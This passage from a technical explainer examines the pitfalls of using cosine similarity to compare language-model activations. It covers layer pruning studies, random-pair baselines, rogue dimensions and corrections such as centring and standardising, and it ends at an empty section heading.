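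First tokens with massive activations distort these figures. Gemma-3-12b, the only model above the reference, fell below it when Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging. For Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token widened the gap from 24% to 41%.

### Comparing what a layer adds

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás, Manning and Potts found that the cosine between neighbouring layers was often close to 1. They attribute this to anisotropy, the tendency of vectors from unrelated inputs to point in similar directions, but the calculation above suggests that small updates would be enough to produce it. They then measured the cosine between each layer's contribution, meaning everything its two sublayers add, and the stream that receives it. This avoids much of the problem because the carried-over vector is on only one side of the comparison. This cosine, a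 in the general formula, varied much more.

They read a negative cosine as erasing features already in the stream, a positive one as strengthening them, and zero as writing something new. The first layer's cosine was near zero, which they take as a sign that it mostly gathers context from neighbouring tokens. The values were then mostly positive for a stretch and largely negative for the rest of the first half. They turned sharply positive around the middle of the network, and later layers strengthened existing features. At about the same depth, contributions became much smaller relative to the stream, although they grew again in the last few layers. The cosines showed a consistent pattern in the other Llama and Qwen models they tested.

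The erasing must be fairly mild. Where the norm of the stream still grows, the cosine a between a layer's contribution and the stream must be above −r/2, where r is the contribution's norm divided by the stream's. For example, a contribution with 0.3 times the stream's norm must have a cosine above −0.15. The norm grows rapidly in this model, so few layers can remove more than they add.

Csordás and colleagues give two caveats. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a contribution can have a non-zero cosine with the stream without affecting the features of interest. A layer may also write new features while it strengthens or erases old ones, and the score does not capture the new ones. If a layer adds 0.3 of the stream's norm in a perpendicular direction and 0.03 along the stream, its cosine is about 0.1, which counts as strengthening, even though the perpendicular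 part makes up 99% of the contribution's squared norm. Since these cosines use the raw stream, a layer could also score positively just by adding to the component that all tokens share.

### Does a high cosine mark a redundant layer?

Researchers often use cosine similarity to choose which layers to delete when shrinking a model. *ShortGPT* (2024) defines a layer's Block Influence as one minus the average cosine between its input and its output, and treats layers with a low score as unimportant. As evidence, it reports that the score correlates positively with the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) after the layer is removed. *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) uses the cosine rather than dot products or Euclidean distances because both of these vary with depth.

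Gromov and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), apply the idea to blocks of layers. They choose a number n, compute the angle between the input to each layer and the input to the layer n places later, and delete the n layers between the two inputs with the smallest angle. A short round of further training, which they call healing, can then repair some of the damage. A simpler version skips the angles, deletes the deepest layers except the last, and always includes healing. Csordás and colleagues report that Gromov's group could remove half of a model's layers without much loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, but could not do the same for mathematics.

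Papers still infer redundancy from the cosine. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) labels layers as idle when their similarity to their neighbour exceeds 95%, as it does for layers 23 to 28 in one of its examples. But layers near that threshold can still change the representation substantially. A perpendicular update of a third of the stream's norm lowers the cosine to about 0.95, and six such layers in a row would turn the vector by about 43 degrees and make it 1.36 times as long.

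The inference also treats different kinds of redundancy as one. *Skip-It?* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, distinguishes them. A layer is geometrically redundant if it barely changes the vector, functionally redundant if removing it barely changes performance on a task, and informationally redundant if its input almost determines its output. A cosine measures only geometric redundancy, and *Skip-It?* notes that a small change in the vector doesn't guarantee a small change in performance.

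In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that the layer with the lowest score (one minus the cosine) can be essential to a model's accuracy. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any small number ε, they construct a transformer that classifies every input correctly and contains a layer with a score of only ε, lower than every other layer's. Without this layer, the model gets every input wrong. This happens because later layers amplify the layer's small change, while other layers make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the output. The proof doesn't show that training produces such transformers.

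Their experiments suggest that something milder happens in practice. They removed the middle layers of Pythia, Mistral and OLMo one at a time and measured accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The negative sign is expected, since removing a layer that turns the vector more should lower accuracy more, but even in Pythia the score accounts for only about a fifth of the variance. The clearest failure is layer 16 of OLMo, which is one of the less relevant layers by cosine. Removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average and reduced the model to chance on a set of difficult science questions.

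Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first and last two layers as obvious outliers. Studies that include these layers may find a stronger correlation for that reason alone. The cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, while guessing among 28 ranks would be wrong in 96.4%. The 93.8% figure is less informative than it looks, because an exact match is a very strict test. When Hinostroza and colleagues counted only substantial errors, the cosine still failed in 53.6% of cases.

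A layer's importance also depends on the task, which the cosine does not reflect. Removing block 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset and by about 1% on a programming dataset. In Mistral, removing block 23 improved accuracy on the mathematics dataset by about 25%. Each layer's cosine scores, however, hardly differed between datasets.

### What happens when the layers are gone

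Hinostroza and colleagues then removed 25% of Llama 3 8B without retraining it afterward. They chose what to remove either by cosine or by the accuracy lost on each task's training set, and recomputed the scores after every removal.

| Test | Accuracy of the full model (%) | 25% removed by cosine | 25% removed by accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 53.2 | 45.7 | 49.6 |
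| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 82.0 | 66.3 | 84.0 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 78.9 | 69.5 | 71.5 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 73.6 | 71.4 | 73.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.1 | 44.1 | 63.0 |
| Mean of all eight tests | 70.0 | 59.5 | 67.5 |

Using the cosine to choose which layers to remove worked well for Winogrande but badly for MMLU, where the model lost about half of its accuracy above the 25% expected by chance with four answer options. Choosing layers by accuracy on a task has an obvious advantage when the test is the same task. But the right-hand column shows that the model could do without a quarter of its layers on several of these tests, though not the quarter chosen using the cosine.

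The cosine did better when one pruned model had to serve all eight tasks, averaging about 60% whatever text the researchers used to compute it. The accuracy criterion reached 65.0% with a mixed sample from all the tasks but only 50.2% with general web text. Perplexity, a common alternative, reached 47.1%. The whole procedure took about 9 minutes with the cosine and 4.6 hours with accuracy. The cosine is a reasonable first guess when the model's eventual use is unknown.

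The effect of choosing different layers to delete is clearest in mathematics. Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell as soon as they began deleting layers from Llama 2 70B. HellaSwag accuracy also fell immediately, while MMLU accuracy held up at first. They took this as evidence that reasoning needs the deeper layers. Hinostroza and colleagues saw similar trends in Llama 3 8B when they chose layers by cosine. When they chose by accuracy instead, GSM8K accuracy barely fell after they removed two blocks, and HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone. So some of the apparent need for every layer came from deleting the wrong ones. The two studies aren't fully comparable, since Gromov and colleagues removed one contiguous block and Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers one by one. In an appendix, Hinostroza and colleagues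 compare both strategies and find some of the trends less pronounced.

Healing, the extra training after pruning, makes successful pruning even weaker evidence that the cosine found the redundant layers, because a healed model could work well after losing almost any quarter of its layers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, models with 25% of their layers removed scored 60.5 after healing when the layers were chosen by accuracy and 59.6 when they were chosen by cosine. Random choice did about as well. The scores differed clearly only when half the layers were removed, with 42.2 for accuracy, 31.2 for the cosine and 20.5 for random choice. Hinostroza and colleagues used the test set to decide when to stop healing, which inflates all of these scores somewhat.

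Two newer methods use the cosine but don't rely on it alone. *SimDiff* (2026) adds measures of how much a layer changes its input, one of them sensitive to rare but large corrections, and retains over 91% of Llama 2 7B's performance with 25% of the model removed. *PCC* (2026) reports that the cosine tends to select consecutive layers for removal while perplexity selects scattered ones, and concludes that repairing the model after pruning is more promising than searching for a better criterion. The cosine probably selects consecutive layers because updates in the second half of many models are relatively small, which raises the cosine for all the layers there.

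### Late layers that change little and matter a lot

In Llama 3.1 70B, the layers in the second half make smaller contributions, so pruning by cosine would remove them first. Csordás and colleagues skipped each layer in turn, passing its input on unchanged, and measured the effect on every later layer and on the output probabilities. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it affected the output as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

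In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for tokens up to some position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They also applied the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the stream at each layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. From the middle of the network onwards, these predictions moved steadily towards the final one. On this account, late layers adjust the probabilities of the next token and compute little that other tokens or layers use.

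DeiT-S shows a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the plateau of high cosines in its upper layers indicates redundancy. But when they applied the final classifier to every layer of a 12-layer model with standard training, training accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. It levelled off earlier, at around layer 7, only in a model they had trained to classify from every layer. This test measures how early the final classifier can produce the right answer, not what happens when a layer is removed, but the standard model's result is hard to explain if the upper layers do nothing.

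The skipping results come from ten GSM8K problems and record the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, so a few tokens could make a late layer look important. Qwen 3 32B also behaves differently from the other tested models. Its early layers seem to work independently and mostly accumulate information, which the model begins to combine across tokens at around layer 40.

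## What cosine do unrelated inputs give?

The layer comparisons above pair a token with itself, so the residual stream keeps their cosines high. For vectors from different inputs, the natural reference point is the null baseline, which is the cosine between unrelated inputs. This baseline is above 0.5 in many language models and above 0.9 in some, although one might expect it to be close to 0 in thousands of dimensions. Two prompts with a cosine of 0.8 may therefore be less alike than a random pair.

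### Random directions and effective dimension

Let u be any nonzero vector and let v point in a uniformly random direction in d dimensions. Rotating both vectors together doesn't change their cosine, so we can turn u onto the first axis, and we can scale v to norm 1. The cosine is then the first coordinate of v. Since v and −v are equally likely, this coordinate has mean 0. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

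With d = 4096, a common width for language models, the cosine of two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. The largest of a million such cosines would usually be below 0.09, and a cosine of 0.2 would be almost 13 standard deviations from 0.

Real activation vectors vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, which makes chance alignments more likely. Let x and y be the activation vectors of two unrelated inputs, and suppose for now that the mean over all inputs is zero. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Its trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the coordinates' variances, which is also the average squared norm. To find the typical size of the dot product, write (x · y)² as xᵀyyᵀx. Averaging over y gives xᵀΣx, and averaging that over x gives tr(Σ²). If the norms vary little, the standard deviation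 of the cosine is about

√tr(Σ²) / tr Σ = 1 / √d_eff, where d_eff = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

The effective dimension d_eff equals the number of coordinates, d, when the vectors vary equally in all directions, and 1 when they vary along a single line. At an effective dimension of 100, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.1, however many coordinates the vectors have. A cosine of 0.2 is only two standard deviations from 0, and about one unrelated pair in twenty would have a cosine above 0.2 or below -0.2.

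A single direction can cause most of this reduction. If it accounts for a share s of the total variance, the effective dimension cannot exceed 1/s². A direction with 10% of the variance limits the effective dimension to 100, even if the representation has 4,096 coordinates. Since the effective dimension can differ between layers, a cosine that unrelated inputs rarely produce at one layer may be common at another.

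### What a shared mean does

An uneven spread widens the range of chance cosines but leaves their average at 0. A non-zero mean raises the average. Write each activation vector as the mean vector m plus a deviation that belongs to that input. The deviations of unrelated inputs cancel out on average, so their average dot product is ‖m‖². The average squared norm is ‖m‖² plus the total variance. Dividing gives

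expected cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + tr Σ)

The representations of two unrelated inputs have a cosine of about the squared length of the mean representation divided by the average squared length of all the representations. If the mean accounts for nine tenths of the average squared length, for example, unrelated inputs have a cosine of about 0.9.

A large mean also compresses the differences between pairs. For two vectors of typical norm whose deviations are roughly perpendicular to m,

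cos(x, y) ≈ p + (1 − p) c

where c is the cosine between the two deviations. With p = 0.9, the whole range of c from −1 to 1 fits between 0.8 and 1. A cosine of 0.95 sounds like near identity, but here it corresponds to deviations with a cosine of only 0.5.

We can compute the average cosine exactly, without these approximations. If we rescale N activation vectors to norm 1 and average them, the squared norm of the result equals the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself. For large N the self-pairs have little effect, so one pass through the data gives the average baseline without sampling pairs.

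Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) report numbers in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* that can be used to check the formula. They took solutions to programming-contest problems in 11 languages, averaged each solution's activation vectors over its tokens, and computed the cosine for 10,000 random pairs at every layer of three models. They also divided the norm of the mean vector by the average norm. The square of this ratio roughly equals the random-pair cosine, as the formula implies.

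| Model | Random-pair cosine across layers | Norm of mean ÷ mean norm | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder (145 million parameters) | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama (7 billion) | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 |

Averaging over tokens is probably a large part of why these baselines are high. It preserves the mean vector that all tokens share, while individual tokens' deviations from that mean partly cancel. In the model from *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds*, the mean vector has 0.33 to 0.44 times the norm of a typical token, so the expected cosine between two single tokens is only about 0.11 to 0.19. If the expected cosine is 0.15 for single tokens and each text consists of 100 independent tokens, averaging divides the variance by 100 and raises the expected cosine to 0.95. The real rise would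 be smaller because tokens in the same text are not independent. A single-token baseline is still the wrong reference for averaged texts, and vice versa.

The random pairs were also not completely unrelated, because both members were always contest programs. The baseline therefore includes any similarity that contest programs share. It suits a comparison between programming languages, but a comparison between code and English would need random pairs drawn from a pool containing both.

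### How common are high baselines?

In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh defined a layer's anisotropy as the expected cosine between randomly sampled words and found high values in several language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, almost any two words had a cosine close to 1. In later layers generally, two random words were nearly as similar as two uses of the same word.

One early explanation for high cosines between unrelated inputs was that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction, which could make all vectors drift. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this with models that read characters or bytes and so have no rare words in their input vocabulary. All of these models had high average cosines in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes tended to have higher averages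 than those that predicted larger units.

The effect also appears outside text. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, the average cosine was at least 0.2 at every layer. Most image transformers had some strongly anisotropic layers, but ViT had low average cosines throughout and MiT was close to 0. Most convolutional networks, an older design for images, were also close to 0. The results for ViT and MiT make "inherent" in the paper's title seem too strong, although an untrained transformer block slightly raised the average cosine of the vectors passing through it.

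Godey and colleagues also tested whether a shared mean explains the pattern by correlating the norm of the mean vector with the average cosine across each model's layers. They found no significant correlation for several models, including GPT-2, HuBERT and one version of Whisper. This is weaker evidence against a shared mean than it seems, because the formula depends on the mean's share of the squared length. In a residual stream, the norm of the mean can grow severalfold while that share hardly changes.

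Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, gives an even higher baseline. It keeps a recurrent state, a fixed-size array that it updates with every token. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, extracted the final state for whole sentences from a version with 130 million parameters. The mean cosine over 1,000 pairs was 0.9999, which corresponds to an angle of about 0.8 degrees. They also trained a classifier on these states to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and it put all 1,043 validation sentences in the larger class.

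Wagh and Singh conclude that the states are too similar for a classifier to use, but in a single run, a classifier trained on the same kind of state reached 79% accuracy on a two-way sentiment task. The small differences between states must therefore carry some information. The cosine figures also vary. A table in the paper gives 0.9992 for the final state and 0.9966 for outputs averaged over tokens, but in a test with ten sentences, the averaged outputs had a mean cosine of only 0.453. The table uses pairs from a sentence-similarity benchmark, many of which are related in meaning, and that may explain part of the gap. Wagh and Singh left centring and similar corrections to future work, so it is unclear how much of the apparent collapse is only a large shared mean.

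### Rogue dimensions

A high baseline could come from a mean spread over thousands of coordinates or from a few very large coordinates. The cosine is a sum over coordinates, where coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. They studied GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, small transformers from 2018 and 2019 with 768 coordinates, and compared them with Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector.

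In the later layers, one to three coordinates contributed most of the average cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel call these coordinates rogue dimensions. XLNet was the extreme case, with a single coordinate contributing 99.0% of the average at layer 10 and 99.6% at layer 11.

A large coordinate does limited harm if it has the same value for every token. It raises all cosines, but the other coordinates still determine which pairs score higher. If the large coordinate varies across tokens, it can also affect the ranking. To distinguish these cases, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinates with the largest contributions and correlated the new cosines with the original ones over the same pairs. The squared correlation, r², is the share of variation in the original cosines that the remaining coordinates can account for.

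| Model and layer | Average random-pair cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after removing one | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |
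| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 0.987 | 0.954 |

In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate mostly determines how cosine similarity ranks token pairs. The other 767 account for less than 5% of the variation in the cosine. A coordinate's share of the average cosine is not a reliable guide to its effect on the ranking. In GPT-2's layer 12, the largest coordinate supplies three quarters of the average, but removing it changes the ranking only moderately. Removing the next two as well changes the ranking drastically.

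The paper also gives r² after removing five coordinates. These values match those for removing three coordinates to three decimal places in every layer of all four transformers. This looks like an error, so the results for removing one or three coordinates are safer to use.

The rogue coordinates respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, much like the massive activations described earlier. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the mean cosine between tokens in the first position was above 0.99, whatever the words were. For tokens in other positions, it was 0.623.

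A coordinate can dominate the cosine even if the model barely relies on it. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was milder in BERT. The dominant coordinates often mattered more than an average coordinate, but far less than their share of the cosine would suggest.

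The test zeroed a coordinate by setting its gain and bias in layer normalisation to zero. This removes the coordinate from the output but not from the standard deviation that rescales all the others, so a large coordinate may still influence the model through that rescaling, which the test didn't measure.

These models are old and small by current standards, but CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, which are newer and larger, also have high baselines. Diera and colleagues didn't split the cosine by coordinate, so it's unclear from their results whether rogue dimensions are responsible. The split takes a few lines of code, and anyone using the cosine on a new model can run it first.

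### Frequent words and constant activations

A single baseline for a whole layer may still be wrong for some kinds of input. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that BERT's cosines are too low for frequent words. They used about 5,400 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts had labelled whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. The more often a word occurred in BERT's training data, the lower the cosine between its two uses, whether or not its meaning was the same. The effect remained after controlling for the number of senses a word has.

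Zhou and colleagues then predicted "same meaning" for every cosine above 0.8, a threshold they had tuned on training data. Among the most frequent tenth of examples, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above 0.8.

Two uses of a frequent word likely have a lower cosine because the word's vectors are more spread out. Zhou and colleagues took ten uses of each of 39,621 words and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing all ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. The formula for a shared mean applies here, with the centre of a word's uses as the mean. If the variance around the centre is a quarter of the centre's squared norm, two uses have an expected cosine of 0.8. Doubling the variance lowers it to 0.67, even if the word's meaning is just as stable.

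Correcting for the effect of frequency is harder than detecting it. On another dataset, where people rated the similarity of two words in context from 1 to 10, adding frequency to a linear model raised the explained variance in the ratings only from 44.3% to 44.6%. Comparing each pair with random pairs of similar frequency does not assume that the effect is linear. The study also used uncorrected BERT vectors, so rogue dimensions may have contributed to its results.

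A related failure occurs when researchers use the cosine to test explanations of single neurons. Suppose someone proposes that a neuron detects red wings. One vector lists the neuron's activation on every image in a dataset, and another has a 1 for every image with red wings and a 0 for the rest. A high cosine between them supports the explanation. These vectors have one entry per input, so they are columns of a representation matrix, not rows.

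Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested cosine similarity and Pearson correlation on an image model trained to recognise features of birds, whose neurons have known concepts. They scored each measure by how reliably it ranked correct neuron–concept pairs above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives almost 0. The cosine scored 0.8985 and the correlation 0.8883. After they added 1 to every activation, the cosine's score fell to 0.0443, while the correlation's stayed the same. These scores come from the paper's table. Its text instead reports a fall from 99.07% to 0.93%, which is also a near-total failure, but the table's figures are more likely to be right because they match the difference printed beside them.

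Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on the ten images out of 100 that show red wings, and 0 on the rest. Its cosine is 1 with "red wings" and 0 with "no red wings". Adding 1 to every activation lowers the cosine with "red wings" to 0.55 and raises the cosine with "no red wings" to 0.83. The constant makes the activation vector resemble any concept present in most images, even one present exactly where the activation was originally 0. Pearson correlation subtracts the mean over inputs, so it is 1 for "red wings" and −1 for "no red wings" both before and after the constant is added.

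Oikarinen and colleagues argue that a neuron's average activation has no functional importance, because the next layer's biases can absorb it. Cosine's weakness was specific to the mean. Without the added constant, it was one of five measures out of 18 that passed their main tests, and it came second to correlation in the average ranking.

*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) reports a similar bias when comparing activations for an image before and after a transformation. The correlation between similarity score and activation size was 0.63 for cosine similarity and 0.11 for Pearson correlation.

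### Baselines and corrections

Researchers can measure a baseline without changing the representations by computing the cosine for many unrelated pairs. They then report the mean and spread, or the share of unrelated pairs that score above the pair of interest. The unrelated pairs should match the real ones in layer, token position, text length, averaging and word frequency. In a comparison between layers, each unrelated pair should combine one input at the earlier layer with a different input at the later one. If the shared mean is the only problem, the cosine between the deviations from that mean is approximately (cos − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average baseline. For example, a cosine of 0.95 with a baseline of 0.9 becomes 0.5. A baseline cannot correct a ranking that depends on one coordinate.

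Centring removes the shared mean. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, it brought the cosines of word vectors much closer to human similarity ratings in most models. It failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue coordinates also vary strongly, because subtracting a mean does not reduce variance.

The drawback of centring is that it removes whatever all the inputs share, which depends on the inputs a researcher chooses. If every prompt is a refusal, the mean contains whatever refusals have in common, and centring removes it. The model may also use the mean. In a transformer, normalisation divides the mean and the deviation by the same norm, so later biases cannot absorb the mean as neatly as Oikarinen and colleagues describe for ordinary neurons.

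Centring a small set also creates negative cosines. With two inputs, the centred vectors are exact opposites, so their cosine is always −1. With N centred vectors of similar norm, the average cosine between pairs is about −1/(N − 1). For the mean vectors of 11 programming languages, that is −0.1, so a slightly negative cosine between two languages isn't evidence that they are opposed. Subtracting a mean computed from a large, separate set of inputs avoids this problem.

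Centring does not remove every confound. Diera and colleagues centred their vectors and still found that differences in program length affected the scores. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between a language's average program length and its similarity to English reached 0.96 in absolute value at one layer. They had to restrict the comparison to programs of 200 to 800 characters.

Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation over the inputs, so that no coordinate can dominate because of its size. It was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, improving agreement with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. After this correction, the final layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers. Earlier reports that late layers lose information about word meaning may therefore have been partly an artefact of the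 measure.

But standardising treats all coordinates as equally important. Suppose two centred vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1. Their cosine is 0.98 before standardising and 0 afterwards. The second value is better only if the model uses the small coordinate as much as the large one. A coordinate that is almost constant may be mostly noise, which standardising amplifies. Standardising also makes the cosine depend on the choice of axes, so it is no longer invariant to rotating both vectors. An alternative is to multiply by the gain of the next layer normalisation, as suggested above for comparing what a sublayer receives. This takes the coordinate weights from the model instead of from the data.

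All-but-the-top, a 2018 method by Mu and Viswanath, removes directions rather than single coordinates. It centres the vectors and then deletes their leading principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. Mu and Viswanath suggest deleting one component for every hundred coordinates, or about seven for BERT. The method helped in most layers that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, but not in the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Deleting one component worked better than deleting seven for RoBERTa, but no number helped significantly in GPT-2's last layer.

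The correction may remove the effect under study, because that effect may be the largest direction of variation. If half the inputs come from one condition and half from another, and their means differ by a vector of norm 10, this difference adds a variance of 25 along its direction. If no other direction has that much variance, the difference becomes the leading component, and the correction deletes most or all of it.

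Rank correlation needs no reference set. It replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and computes Pearson correlation on the ranks. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averages 180 while the others are mostly between −2 and 2. When that coordinate ranks first of 768 in both vectors, it contributes only about 0.4% of a perfect score. Rank correlation improved agreement with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did.

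Converting values to ranks also discards the sizes of the remaining coordinates, and it doesn't remove a mean spread over many of them. Rank correlation also does badly when most entries are close to zero, because their order is mostly noise. In the neuron tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, where most images neither activate a neuron nor contain its concept, rank correlation scored 0.09 on average and Pearson correlation scored 0.88.

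For most comparisons within one model, a reasonable default is to subtract the mean vector of a large, varied set of inputs and report the resulting cosine beside the raw cosine and its random-pair baseline. Standardising is worth adding when a breakdown by coordinate shows that a few coordinates contribute most of the score. If a finding appears only after one correction, the other results belong in the report too, because each correction rests on a different assumption about which parts of the vector matter.

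## Does a high cosine mean that the model treats two vectors alike?

A model can respond very differently to two vectors with a high cosine, even though they point in nearly the same direction. Its response depends on the weights it applies to them, and the cosine is computed without those weights.

Let h = (6, 0, 8), which has norm 10, and suppose a later layer computes the score −0.5x + 12y + 0.01z from the coordinates (x, y, z). A logistic function turns the score into a probability. The score for h is −2.92, so the probability is 5%. Changing the second coordinate from 0 to 0.5 adds a component perpendicular to h and 5% as long. The new vector has a cosine of 0.999 with h, but its score is 3.08 and its probability is 96%.

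A model can also treat two vectors alike when their cosine is low. Flipping the sign of h's third coordinate gives (6, 0, −8), which has the same norm as h and a cosine of −0.28 with it. The score falls only from −2.92 to −3.08, and the probability stays between 4% and 5%.

Trained models show milder versions of both failures. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the direction of the residual stream, but removing it cut the model's accuracy by two thirds. In GPT-2's final layers, zeroing the rogue dimensions that dominate the cosine hardly changed the model's predictions.

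### When training leaves the cosine undetermined

Training may not determine the cosine at all, which is a more basic problem. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for recommender systems, which predict what a user will like from past choices. The data are a matrix X with one row per user and one column per item. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where the rows of XA are user embeddings and the rows of B are item embeddings. The predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their embeddings.

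Steck and colleagues compare two training objectives, both of which add a penalty of strength λ to the squared prediction error:

1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The first objective depends on A and B only through their product. Multiplying each column of A by its own factor and dividing the matching column of B by the same factor leaves the product unchanged. In matrix form, A becomes AD and B becomes BD⁻¹, where D is any invertible diagonal matrix. The predictions and the objective's value stay the same, but the cosines between items change.

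Suppose two items have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has embedding (2, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, and the items have a cosine of 0. If we triple the items' first coordinate and divide the user's by three, the scores don't change, but the items' cosine becomes 0.8. If we instead divide the items' original first coordinate by three and triple the user's, the cosine becomes −0.8, again with the same scores.

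The second objective rules this out because it penalises the two sets of embeddings separately. If a column has squared norm p in the user matrix and q in the item matrix, multiplying the user column by d and dividing the item column by d changes the penalty to pd² + q/d². This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so each column has only one optimal scale. The only change still allowed is rotating both sets of embeddings together, which doesn't affect cosines.

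The most extreme result occurs under the first objective when the embeddings have as many coordinates as there are items. The optimal product is then VSVᵀ, where V is an orthogonal matrix computed from the data and S is diagonal. One valid split is A = VS and B = V. The rows of V are perpendicular unit vectors, so any two different items have a cosine of 0, even if the same people like both. Another valid split, A = V and B = VS, gives the same recommendations but generally different item cosines.

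Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained embeddings with 50 coordinates. Under the first objective, different rescalings produced very different cosines between items. They compared the versions in plots but did not score how well each one recovered the clusters. The second objective gives unique cosines, but these are not necessarily good measures of similarity in meaning, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best.

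Steck and colleagues compare the first penalty to dropout, which randomly hides inputs during training, and the second to weight decay. They expect similar or larger problems in deep networks because these often combine such methods, but they did not test any deep networks.

### Does normalising during training help?

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective. Requiring every item embedding to have norm 1 during training rules out most rescalings. Normalising after training does not fix the problem, because the arbitrary factors have already changed the embeddings' directions. Contrastive methods such as CLIP, which trains a network to match images with captions, normalise the embeddings before computing the loss.

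The argument is broadly right, but its proof has a gap. Bouhsine claims that any rescaling other than D = I takes at least one item off the unit sphere, but a longer first coordinate can compensate for a shorter second one. The items (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are a counterexample. Multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 gives (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have norm 1, but their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.5. Dividing the users' coordinates by the same factors preserves every score.

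Each item adds a condition that the factors must satisfy, so this kind of compensation soon becomes impossible as the number of items grows. For k coordinates, k items in general position rule out every diagonal rescaling except changes of sign, which don't affect cosines. Ruling out all invertible linear transformations except rotations and reflections takes k(k + 1)/2 items, or 1,275 for 50 coordinates. The simulation has only 1,000 items, so normalising them alone would still leave some freedom. Normalising the users as well would add 20,000 conditions.

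Bouhsine's reply is of little direct help with hidden activations. Contrastive training constrains a network's final output vector, but next-token training never compares two hidden vectors by their cosine. Bouhsine concedes that deep networks and normalisation after training are problem cases. However, many transformers normalise the residual stream before each sublayer during training, which removes much of the freedom.

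### Unembeddings have no fixed origin

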